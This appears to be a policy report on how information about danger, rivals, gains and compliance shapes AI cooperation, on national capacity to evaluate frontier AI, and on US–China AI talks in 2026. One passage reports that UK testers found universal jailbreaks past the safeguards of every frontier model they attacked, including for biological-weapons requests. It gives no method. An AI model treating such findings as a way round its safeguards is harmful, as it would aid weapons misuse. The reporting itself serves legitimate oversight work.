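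However, even an uncertain danger makes groups a little more willing to cooperate. According to the literature review in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

### A rival's position

Unlike the students, states and developers have something to gain from getting ahead of one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the winner builds a very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

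A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

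| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

In the column with enmity 1, a team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. If it lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but it also adds a point of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose full safety.

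A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. With a capability of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, whatever its rival's capability. But weak teams seldom win, which limits the danger. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one that is at least 1 ahead takes no risk. Two strong teams that are nearly level will therefore both take risks that they would not take if each knew only its own capability.

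When teams are less hostile to each other and their capabilities vary less, it is safer for them to know every team's capability than only their own, so more information about a rival does not always mean more danger. The safest condition is one in which teams do not know even their own capability, but this is rare today. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to it in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their systems constantly and have a fair idea of how good they are.

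The model also leaves out luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it for a race between two states. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory very likely, and measure this with a number *m*. A state with performance *k*₁ beats one with performance *k*₂ with probability

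*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

In this model, states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners on safety to win when they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, which assumes high enmity, the first effect is stronger when *m* is below about 6. Above that, public information is more dangerous than private information. When luck matters a great deal, sacrificing safety helps a state so little that even close rivals stay careful.

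Nobody can measure *m* for AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably believe a race is decisive when they expect fast and predictable progress. In 1939–40, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on a secret bomb program. If AI is following the same course, telling rivals how close they are is becoming riskier.

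A wide gap may not be reassuring either. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this line of work as finding that the risk grows with the gap when enmity is high. Rivals could also use what they know about the gap to make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact works only for some sizes of gap, so the parties would need a good idea of how far along each of them is.

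### Who gains

Countries may find it easier to agree before they know which of them will benefit. Economists call this ignorance the "veil of uncertainty". Na and Shin (1998) argued in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* that countries are more alike before they know the facts, and that similar countries cooperate more readily. They concluded that better scientific information could do harm.

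The model in Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty: Does the Veil of Uncertainty Help?* starts with three countries. Cutting pollution by *y* units costs a country *y*²/2. Each unit cut anywhere is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third, but no country knows which value is its own, so each expects a benefit of 2 per unit. If all three cooperate, they cut 6 units each, and each expects a net gain of 18. A country that stayed out would also expect 18, because it would spend less on its own cuts and still benefit from the others', so it has no reason to leave.

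Once the countries learn their benefits, the one that values each unit at 1 would have a net gain of 0 from full cooperation and 10.5 from staying out, so it leaves. The country that values each unit at 2 then also does better outside the agreement, with 10 instead of 9.5, and the agreement collapses. The average gain falls from 18 to less than 10.

The full agreement was already fragile, because it depended on the model's assumption that an indifferent country joins. Without this assumption, two countries would cooperate before learning, which is still better than none. The three countries could also save the agreement with payments. Leaving would be worth 10.5, 18 and 22.5 to them, or 51 in total, while full cooperation yields 54, so the countries that gain most can pay the reluctant one to stay. Finus and Pintassilgo show that with such payments and at least ten countries, learning first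 leads to a better result than never learning.

The effect of better information also depends on what the countries are uncertain about. Suppose that all three have the same benefit, but do not know whether it is 1 or 3. If they learn which it is, their interests stay aligned and they can match their cuts to the size of the problem, which raises their expected gain from 18 to 22.5.

Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, an early version of work he published in 2007, found that better information has less consistent effects when all countries share the same uncertainty. In his model, a country either cuts its pollution or does not. Suppose a country's own benefit from cutting is equally likely to be 16% or 40% of the cost. If countries know which it is before joining, a stable agreement has seven members in the first case and three in the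 second, or five on average. It has four if they never find out, and three if they find out after joining but before acting. If the higher benefit has only a 10% chance, learning could change the size of the agreement from six members to either seven or three. A bigger agreement is not necessarily better, because agreements in this model are large when each country has little to gain from cutting.

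Later work is also divided. In *Learning and international environmental agreements* (2008), Kolstad and Ulph concluded that learning generally lowers the welfare an agreement can achieve. In *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita extended the three-country model to any number of countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

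For AI, these results seem to favour negotiating early, while nobody is sure who will gain. Leicht objects to early agreements on the grounds that governments will change their minds about AI. This points to a weakness in the models where countries learn after joining, which assume that members cannot leave, although a real government could. Uncertainty about who will gain from AI is also limited, because everyone can see that the United States and China are ahead. Wilkinson and colleagues found that middle powers were anxious about access, which fits the theory, as these governments became less keen on strict rules once they saw what they might lose. Payments could take the form of access to frontier AI.

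### A rival's compliance

The example of the ten states can illustrate when information about cheating matters, although none of these models is mainly about cheating. If the states know that the threshold is 100, they hardly need to check on each other, because a state that cheats would trigger the disaster and suffer from it too.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 200, checking each other's contributions can make cooperation possible. Suppose that the states face the same choice every year, can survive a disaster, and have agreed to give up 20 units each. A state that secretly gives nothing saves 20 and raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which costs it 4 on average. It gains 16 a year for as long as nobody notices. If the others find out and stop giving too, the cheater loses 40 a year to disasters instead of giving 20, which leaves it 20 a year worse off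 than if everyone had kept giving. A state that cares about the future will not cheat if it expects the others to notice quickly. The threat of later retaliation will not deter a state that faces the choice only once or would not survive the first disaster.

Verification can therefore support restraint even when scientists cannot say where the danger begins. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly note that information plays a different role once agreements are possible, because each state can make its restraint depend on what the other does.

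Information about compliance may be hard to separate from information about a rival's position. An inspector who confirms that a rival has stayed below a limit on computing power may also learn how advanced the rival's AI is. Such inspections pose a security risk, and the race models suggest that two rivals who learn they are close could respond by cutting corners on safety. A check that showed only whether the rival was under the limit would avoid much of this problem.

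### How far the models apply to AI

Each group of models covers only some of the four kinds of information:

| Better information about | Threshold games | Race models | Treaty-membership models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared danger | Helps once the range is narrow enough | States that expect a worse disaster take more care | Helps match effort to the danger, with mixed effects on membership |
| A rival's position | Not modelled | Helps if luck matters a lot, and can harm if small leads decide the race | Not modelled |
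| Who gains | Not modelled, as players are identical | Not modelled | Often harms, unless the winners pay the losers |
| A rival's compliance | Hardly needed with a known threshold | No agreement to comply with | Not modelled, as members act jointly |

The threshold games have identical players, so the burden is easy to share. In AI, most of the burden would fall on the United States and China. If one of the ten states had to supply 45 of the 100 units, it would save 45 by dropping out and lose only 40, so restraint would fail even with a known threshold. Contributions in these games also add up, whereas a single AI developer could build a dangerous system while everyone else held back. In that respect AI is more like the race models, in which the danger depends on how careful the winner is.

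The students also knew the possible thresholds, the odds and the money at stake. Governments have no comparable figures for AI, and their officials answer to constituents who may want different things. The experiments are good evidence that people respond to incentives roughly as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence about what governments would do.

In the models, information is also always true and free. Information about capabilities is "public" when both sides know the facts for certain, and a rival's public statements cannot provide that certainty. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that he hoped the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles faster instead. By 1961 it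 had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. A government that cannot test what developers and rivals claim about their AI systems could make the same mistake.

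## How well can governments assess AI today?

Few governments can independently test what developers and rivals claim about frontier AI. Many more have AI laws, strategies and committees, so a survey of official documents makes governments look more capable than the record of the institutes that do the testing does.

### Readiness on paper

In November 2026, Qiao and colleagues published an assessment of 24 countries. It grades each country on 22 indicators, from D up to A, with S as the top grade. The indicators fall into six groups: institutions, technical evaluation, compliance, monitoring and response, accountability, and international coordination. They are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a law requires companies to report AI incidents. Researchers answered the questions from public sources, using the laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026 and official actions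 since January 2024. Countries with an A or an S have what Qiao and colleagues call "relatively stable arrangements".

| Indicator | Countries with an A or S |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Safety research | Nearly half |
| Emergency response and review afterwards | About 40% |
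| Adversarial testing and tests of whole systems | Under 40% |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter |
| Controls on deployment | About a fifth |

The indicators at the top of the table are easier for a government to meet than those at the bottom. A country can earn an A for standards without anyone in government testing a model, by adopting international standards word for word, taking part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI and publishing a plan for further standards. The questions on monitoring cover risk lists, situation reports and public warnings, which officials can write from other people's research. For incident reporting, the researchers looked for a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses and evidence that an authority had handled a real case. Many governments therefore publish warnings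 about AI but have no regular way of hearing from the companies and users who see incidents first.

The 13 high-income countries scored best overall and led clearly in safety research, evaluation and specialised bodies. Eight upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, scored well below them. The three poorer countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, scored about the same as the middle group, although they were weaker in technical evaluation. These three are too few and too different to represent poorer countries in general. Qiao and colleagues chose countries partly because enough public information was available, so the average government is probably less ready than these results suggest.

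Members of the writing group worked at Chinese universities, a Beijing AI institute and the World Internet Conference itself. Outside contributors included the British Standards Institution and the France-based group SaferAI, but also developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax. Other researchers can check the grades against the published criteria, and there are no overall scores or rankings.

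A larger problem is that public documents are incomplete. The researchers recorded a "no" when they found no evidence, so a government that keeps its work secret looks like one that does none. They also excluded military uses. In other respects the method is too generous. It covers a country's companies and universities as well as its government, and a developer's published tests of its own model count towards the grade for adversarial testing. A country with strong developers could therefore score well even if no official could repeat those tests. An AI institute also earns the same credit whatever its size, even if nobody is in charge of it.

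### What the institutes have to work with

The US center, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Both bodies rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. According to its official description, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations and is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

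The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more legal power than its British counterpart but less testing experience. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. It had over 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts.

Other institutes are mainly research and advisory bodies. Japan's sits in a state agency for information technology, South Korea's in a public research institute and Singapore's in a university. India's is a network of universities and research bodies, and China's is also a network. Canada founded its institute in 2024 and promised it C$50 million over five years. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on companies, but a ministry enforces them, not the institute.

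British testing shows what a well-funded institute can learn. The British institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, brought together results on more than 30 frontier systems. For every system whose safeguards they attacked, the testers found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards that works across a range of harmful requests. For requests about biological weapons, finding one took about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Developers have since replaced both models. Each developer could describe its own safeguards, but only a team that had attacked both models could tell that one set was far harder to break and that neither was secure.

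### CAISI's unsettled year

In April 2026 CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost his job within days of starting. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) noted that nobody had given a reason. Arvind Raman, who already runs the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director, NIST Chief Raman to Serve*, 2026). By early November the center still had no permanent head.

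It did have a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

The center has also become less open. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking about this in August. In November ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

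The center has continued to publish methods, as well as assessments of Chinese models, since the reported order, so the order may have applied mainly to American models. Its news list on the NIST website includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released after the order, on 16 June and 14 August. Two other items carry the center's new name, so they are more recent still: guidance on handling incidents while training and testing AI, and a draft on evaluating "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what a person could do without it. The public can comment on the draft until February 2027.

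Documents about testing have also been hard to obtain. In September the administration reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under freedom-of-information law. The administration then declined to hand over key documents on its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

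Congress, the public and other governments now have less information for assessing AI than they did in early 2026. US officials may still know as much as they did then, because secret evaluations can inform a president as well as published ones can. The grades in the 24-country assessment would hardly change, because reports published since January 2024 still count.

### Awareness, speed and response

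Testing is only one part of national capacity, and two studies from late 2025 examined the rest. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers argued that the US government needed to notice what AI can do, change policy quickly and contain incidents.

On awareness, they wanted CAISI to become the lead agency for AI risks, with enough money to do the job. They also wanted officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, and expected voluntary arrangements to weaken as companies had more to lose from being open. A year later, CAISI was operating on $10 million under an acting director, and developers were still cooperating voluntarily.

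Speed matters because safeguards take time to develop. Egan and colleagues therefore recommended writing contingency plans for particular scenarios. They also proposed a working group, led jointly by the White House's science office and the National Security Council, that would report regularly to Congress. As Open Magazine describes it, the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in September 2026 has a similar coordinating role. It is not yet clear whether the force can speed up decisions.

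The CNAS report called for regular incident exercises with companies and a formal review after each serious incident. It also recommended talking with other countries, including adversaries, about real-time response.

Egan and colleagues addressed an administration that disliked regulation, and presented preparation as a way to protect American leadership in AI. Their argument would also justify building capacity for competition alone. The center's mandate already leans toward competition. NIST says the center should represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help ensure US dominance of international standards.

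*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Europe was not ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. European institutions had limited awareness of progress at the frontier, and their policies were fragmented between the EU and its member states. Europe also had a weak bargaining position, with about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and companies 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. The study recommended that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparedness, modelled on Mario Draghi's influential 2024 report on the European economy.

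These conclusions rest on a review of about 300 English-language publications, none later than November 2025. Such a review can establish what Europe has published and built, but it is less suited to measuring what officials in Paris or Warsaw know, since much of their work is confidential or in other languages.

### Does an institute's knowledge reach ministers?

An evaluation affects policy only if someone with authority reads it, understands it and can act on it. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. None of the 130 questions in the 24-country assessment is about whether a minister saw an evaluation before making a decision. The closest are about whether civil servants receive AI training and whether a coordinating body has published anything.

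Some leaders clearly recognize that AI is advancing fast. In a 2025 speech that Negele and colleagues quote, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but now expected it "already next year". Yet the same study found that the institutions around her were poorly equipped to follow frontier AI. A leader can adopt a forecast from developers or the news without having anyone to check it, and may abandon it when the news changes.

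AI is also hard to judge from occasional news. Models often do very well on difficult exams and poorly on tasks that seem simple. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many commentators found it disappointing, and some concluded that progress had stalled. Negele and colleagues point out that its results on several widely used tests were in line with the trend. An institute that had followed those tests for years could have told a minister this within days.

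How directly an assessment body could inform government decisions depends on where it sits. The UK institute is inside a government department, under a minister. At the EU AI Office, specialists work in the same organisation as the people who enforce the law, which should narrow the gap between expertise and authority. CAISI is inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, so its findings must pass through more layers of government to reach decision-makers.

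Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, some people think this could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Both could happen. The arrangement would bring experts closer to decision-makers, but an informal channel may leave few records, making it hard for Congress or a foreign partner to find out whether anyone had changed a result. Other governments would then have less reason to trust the center's assessments, even accurate ones.

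### Borrowing capacity

Most countries will not build an institute like Britain's. They can still obtain some of what it does, in several ways.

Neighbouring countries could share an institute. The EU AI Office already does part of this job for 27 states. If ten countries split a budget the size of the UK's, each would pay about $8 million a year, less than the United States spends on CAISI. A group with a large combined market would also have a better chance of getting access to models than any member alone. Members would have to agree on what to test first, who may see the results and what to do when a finding embarrasses one of them. Each would still need a few people who could explain the results to its ministers.

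Hiring outside evaluators is quicker, and even the US government does it. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a test it had made through a partnership with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. But outside evaluators charge a fee and may have ties to the companies they assess. Meta, a developer of frontier AI, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A government that hires such a firm needs someone who can tell whether the test was fair.

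Governments can save money by using shared tools. Any government can download Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running evaluations, but it does not come with specialists, computing power or access to unreleased models. If test questions are shared publicly, a model may score well because it saw them during training. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's platform will use data that is not available elsewhere. Secret questions are harder to train on, but other governments then have to trust results they cannot check.

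A fourth route is through the United Nations, whose General Assembly adopted a resolution in 2024 on international cooperation to build AI capacity. Qiao and colleagues want such cooperation to provide cheap public tools, materials in local languages and years of technical support, so that countries can maintain the tools themselves. Recipients would spend little money, but they would have to supply staff and retain them after training, when private employers might pay more. The resolution is not binding and did not create a fund like the one that paid for ozone offices in developing countries.

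One objection to all these routes is that they make a government dependent on whoever assesses the systems. The assessor chooses which systems to test and which results to share, and it can stop. Any government that relied on CAISI's public reports about American models appears to have lost that source in June 2026 because of a decision in Washington. A government considering rules for American AI would also be asking for evidence from CAISI, whose mandate includes opposing foreign rules it considers unnecessary. The United States would have similar grounds for doubting a Chinese institute's assessment of a Chinese model.

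A country without any evaluators already depends on what developers tell it. If it borrowed evaluations from foreign institutes, using several would reduce the risk of depending on them, because others could continue if one stopped, and conflicting results would be a warning sign. A small domestic team could reduce the risk further by repeating a sample of the borrowed tests on models it can access. It could not examine a frontier system before release, but it could tell a minister which foreign results had held up and which the government was taking on trust.

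## What do the US–China talks on AI show about national capacity?

Most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments could do more together about the technology than any other pair. They have held official talks on AI since 2024, with long gaps, but none of their few agreements limits what a developer may build. This may be because neither government is organised to negotiate about frontier AI, or because their leaders want different things.

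### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Accounts differ on whether the Americans brought technical experts. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, they did, but China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted from the risks of AI to politics and trade. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026), from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes the channel as the work of generalist diplomats and security staff, with technical expertise "sorely lacking". On either account, at least one side lacked technical specialists.

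Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. Making it required very little national capacity, since neither state had to test an AI model. The Geneva channel did not outlast the Biden administration.

MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when the developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access so they could improve their defences. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Five weeks later, at a summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China announced this as a formal outcome. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed it with the press, but a month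 later the US government had not issued its own statement.

The two countries have held at least one session of the dialogue. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led trade talks in New York that included a session on AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz reported that Bessent worked on a channel for reporting AI incidents at the New York talks, and Trump and Xi agreed to it at the White House later that week. They also planned another round of the dialogue for November. The White House said that both sides would now call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)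 still called it artificial intelligence.

The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the other leaders there that the United States would not let regulation stifle AI. News agencies differed on what kind of regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he objected to strict regulation of any kind, while *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from Turkey's Anadolu Ajansı, reports that he objected to global regulation. In his meeting with Trump, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

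The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting does not mention this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place.

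### Five functions in many offices

The Asia Society analysis argues that such talks will struggle because each government divides the necessary work among offices that do not act together. It identifies five functions: technical evaluation, security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political decision-making. The table lists the main bodies responsible for each.

| Function | United States | China |
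|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | CAISI; the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Security review | National Security Agency (NSA); other cyber and intelligence agencies | Ministries of state security and public security; the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department; White House science office | National Development and Reform Commission; industry and science ministries |
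| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury, which led the New York talks | Foreign Ministry; He Lifeng's trade team, which led the New York talks |
| Political decision | The president and his closest advisers | Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee |

In the United States, the specialists who know most about testing AI models have little power over those models. CAISI can make recommendations but cannot stop a release. The NSA has far more influence, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the first rounds of talks with China. The Energy Department's laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Treasury has influence with the president, but it has not traditionally worked on AI, and Bessent has a small staff.

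China's gap between expertise and authority differs from the American one. Developers need clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China to offer generative AI services, a power no American agency has. But the Cyberspace Administration mainly controls online information and data, and no Chinese body is clearly responsible for judging whether a frontier model is dangerous. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad and relies on outside experts, such as those at Tsinghua University. It cannot give orders to the planning commission, the security ministries or the military. He Lifeng has more authority, but other senior leaders oversee science policy and the Cyberspace Administration.

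Even the most similar US and Chinese bodies are poorly matched. CAISI, the US body, is a single agency that has testing agreements with five large American developers. China's counterpart to the AI institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that its founders presented around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several members do. To compare results with China, CAISI would have to choose among those members, none of which could represent the Chinese government. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist. CAISI is also an awkward partner for China, because Chinese officials may regard its assessments of Chinese models as political.

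This difference in form need not prevent cooperation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes already links bodies of several kinds. China could also appoint one laboratory to act for it, and the Asia Society analysis expresses hope that the talks will push it to do so. The two sides could build on a Chinese standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, which covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI.

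A government does not need to put all five functions in one place. The US position on the first ozone treaty also came from many separate offices, and the treaty still went ahead. But those offices had a process for settling their differences, and the Asia Society analysis finds no such process for frontier AI in either the US or China.

### Would better-matched institutions have changed the outcome?

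If poor organisation is the main obstacle, we would expect leaders to endorse cooperation that stalls once officials have to define terms or compare results, with progress following when a government strengthens its institutions. If the leaders' aims are the obstacle, we would expect them to agree only to measures that require them to give up little, with progress following when their aims change, whatever the state of their institutions.

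Some of the record fits both explanations. The Lima statement needed little expertise, but it also required neither side to give anything up. The governments have not said which incidents the new channel covers, perhaps because they lack the people to work it out, or because each prefers not to commit itself.

The two governments restarted their talks and agreed on the incident channel while CAISI had no settled leadership. American institutions were, if anything, less ready than before, so an improvement in their readiness cannot explain the revival. Mythos is a better explanation, because it vividly showed a danger that both governments face from criminals and other third parties. The leaders may have gained strategic understanding as a result, but if so, they learned from a developer's announcement before their own institutes had improved.

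Washington's silence after the May summit was more likely a political choice than a result of weak institutions. The Asia Society analysis took it as an early sign that the United States was institutionally less ready than China. But the White House published a fact sheet on the dialogue in September without having closed the gaps that the analysis describes, and writing a fact sheet takes no technical skill.

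Comparing the Geneva and New York talks suggests that authority mattered more than expertise, at least for setting up a channel. Bessent and He are better matched than the Geneva delegations were, since each leads his country's trade negotiations and can speak for his president. It is not known whether either brought technical specialists to the AI session. The two sides agreed on the channel within days, whereas the Geneva talks led to no lasting process. The comparison is rough because the New York talks also took place just before a summit at which both leaders wanted results.

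At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. That objection to binding limits does not depend on whether his officials can assess a model, and a Chinese agency identical to CAISI would not have resolved it.

Xi and Trump differ on AI, but less than the headlines imply. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) both contrasted Xi's concern for safety with Trump's resistance to regulation. But in the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi asked for communication and coordination, not limits on developers. IANS reported that he also urged other economies at the APEC summit to adopt AI more widely. Neither leader publicly offered to restrain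 his own country's companies, and neither has proposed binding limits to the other, so they may disagree less about such limits than their speeches suggest.

Rivalry has not prevented smaller agreements. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. The meeting went ahead, and Bessent said afterwards that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

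Conflicting aims are therefore a good explanation for the lack of binding limits, and weak institutions do not explain why talks took so long to resume. The Asia Society argument is most plausible for cooperation that goes beyond talks but falls short of binding limits. The argument is only that, although mistrust and competition are fundamental, poor organisation can also defeat cooperation even when leaders want it.

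The planned exchange of testing methods will provide better evidence about national capacity. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something he expected to happen. Both sides would give up much less than they would by limiting their developers, but the exchange needs people who understand the tests. If it stalls despite the leaders' continued support because nobody can decide who should attend or what a result means, the institutions are probably at fault. If both governments send qualified teams with permission to share their methods, and the teams share nothing of value, conflicting interests are the better explanation. According to the Asia Society analysis, any durable arrangement will take at least one to two years, so the lack of visible results by late 2026 is weak evidence for either explanation.

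### What the dialogue could cover

MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to begin with a few risks they can treat as technical problems: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause disaster in critical infrastructure. Specialists would compare how they test for these risks before a model's release and how they reduce them. Each government would decide for itself what to adopt, an approach Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action.

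This plan leaves out the subjects most likely to cause an argument. The United States would not ask China to give up open-source models, which anyone can download and modify and which most Chinese developers release. China would not get access to the most capable American models. Export controls on chips would stay in separate talks. But the governments have made the dialogue part of their trade consultations, where officials bargain over tariffs. The same people now handle subjects that MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep apart, and a breakdown over trade could end the AI talks too. The advantage is that the negotiators have their presidents' attention.

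Other proposals go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo suggested a crisis-management mechanism with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, military escalation and model theft. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander considered this too ambitious for the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed on the incident channel, which is part of what Triolo proposed, but they have announced no red lines. Caution about what the leaders would accept proved somewhat excessive, perhaps because a channel with no stated duties commits them to little.

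A third approach is to begin with extreme dangers that threaten both countries equally. The Asia Society analysis suggests that biological, chemical and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss than cyberattacks, because neither government wants AI to help terrorists or other states get such weapons. Cyberattacks also threaten both countries, but each government carries them out. Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure, and Bessent has called Chinese AI models "dangerous" because attackers use them. An exchange about cyber tests could therefore show a rival what to attack or how far ahead it is, and the race models suggest that this knowledge can make both sides less careful.

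To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, testers must know the correct answers, which are secret. It would be easier for the two governments to compare how they design a test, who marks the answers and what score would worry them than to exchange the questions. The trade officials who led the New York session could not make even this comparison without the Energy Department's laboratories or similar specialists.

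Loss of control over AI is harder to put on an agenda. The Asia Society analysis includes it only in its most optimistic scenario, along with AI systems that improve themselves. Xi's insistence on human control and the understanding on military AI show that both leaders can endorse the general idea of human control. Specialists would still have to agree on what counts as losing control and how to test for it.

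### Experts outside government

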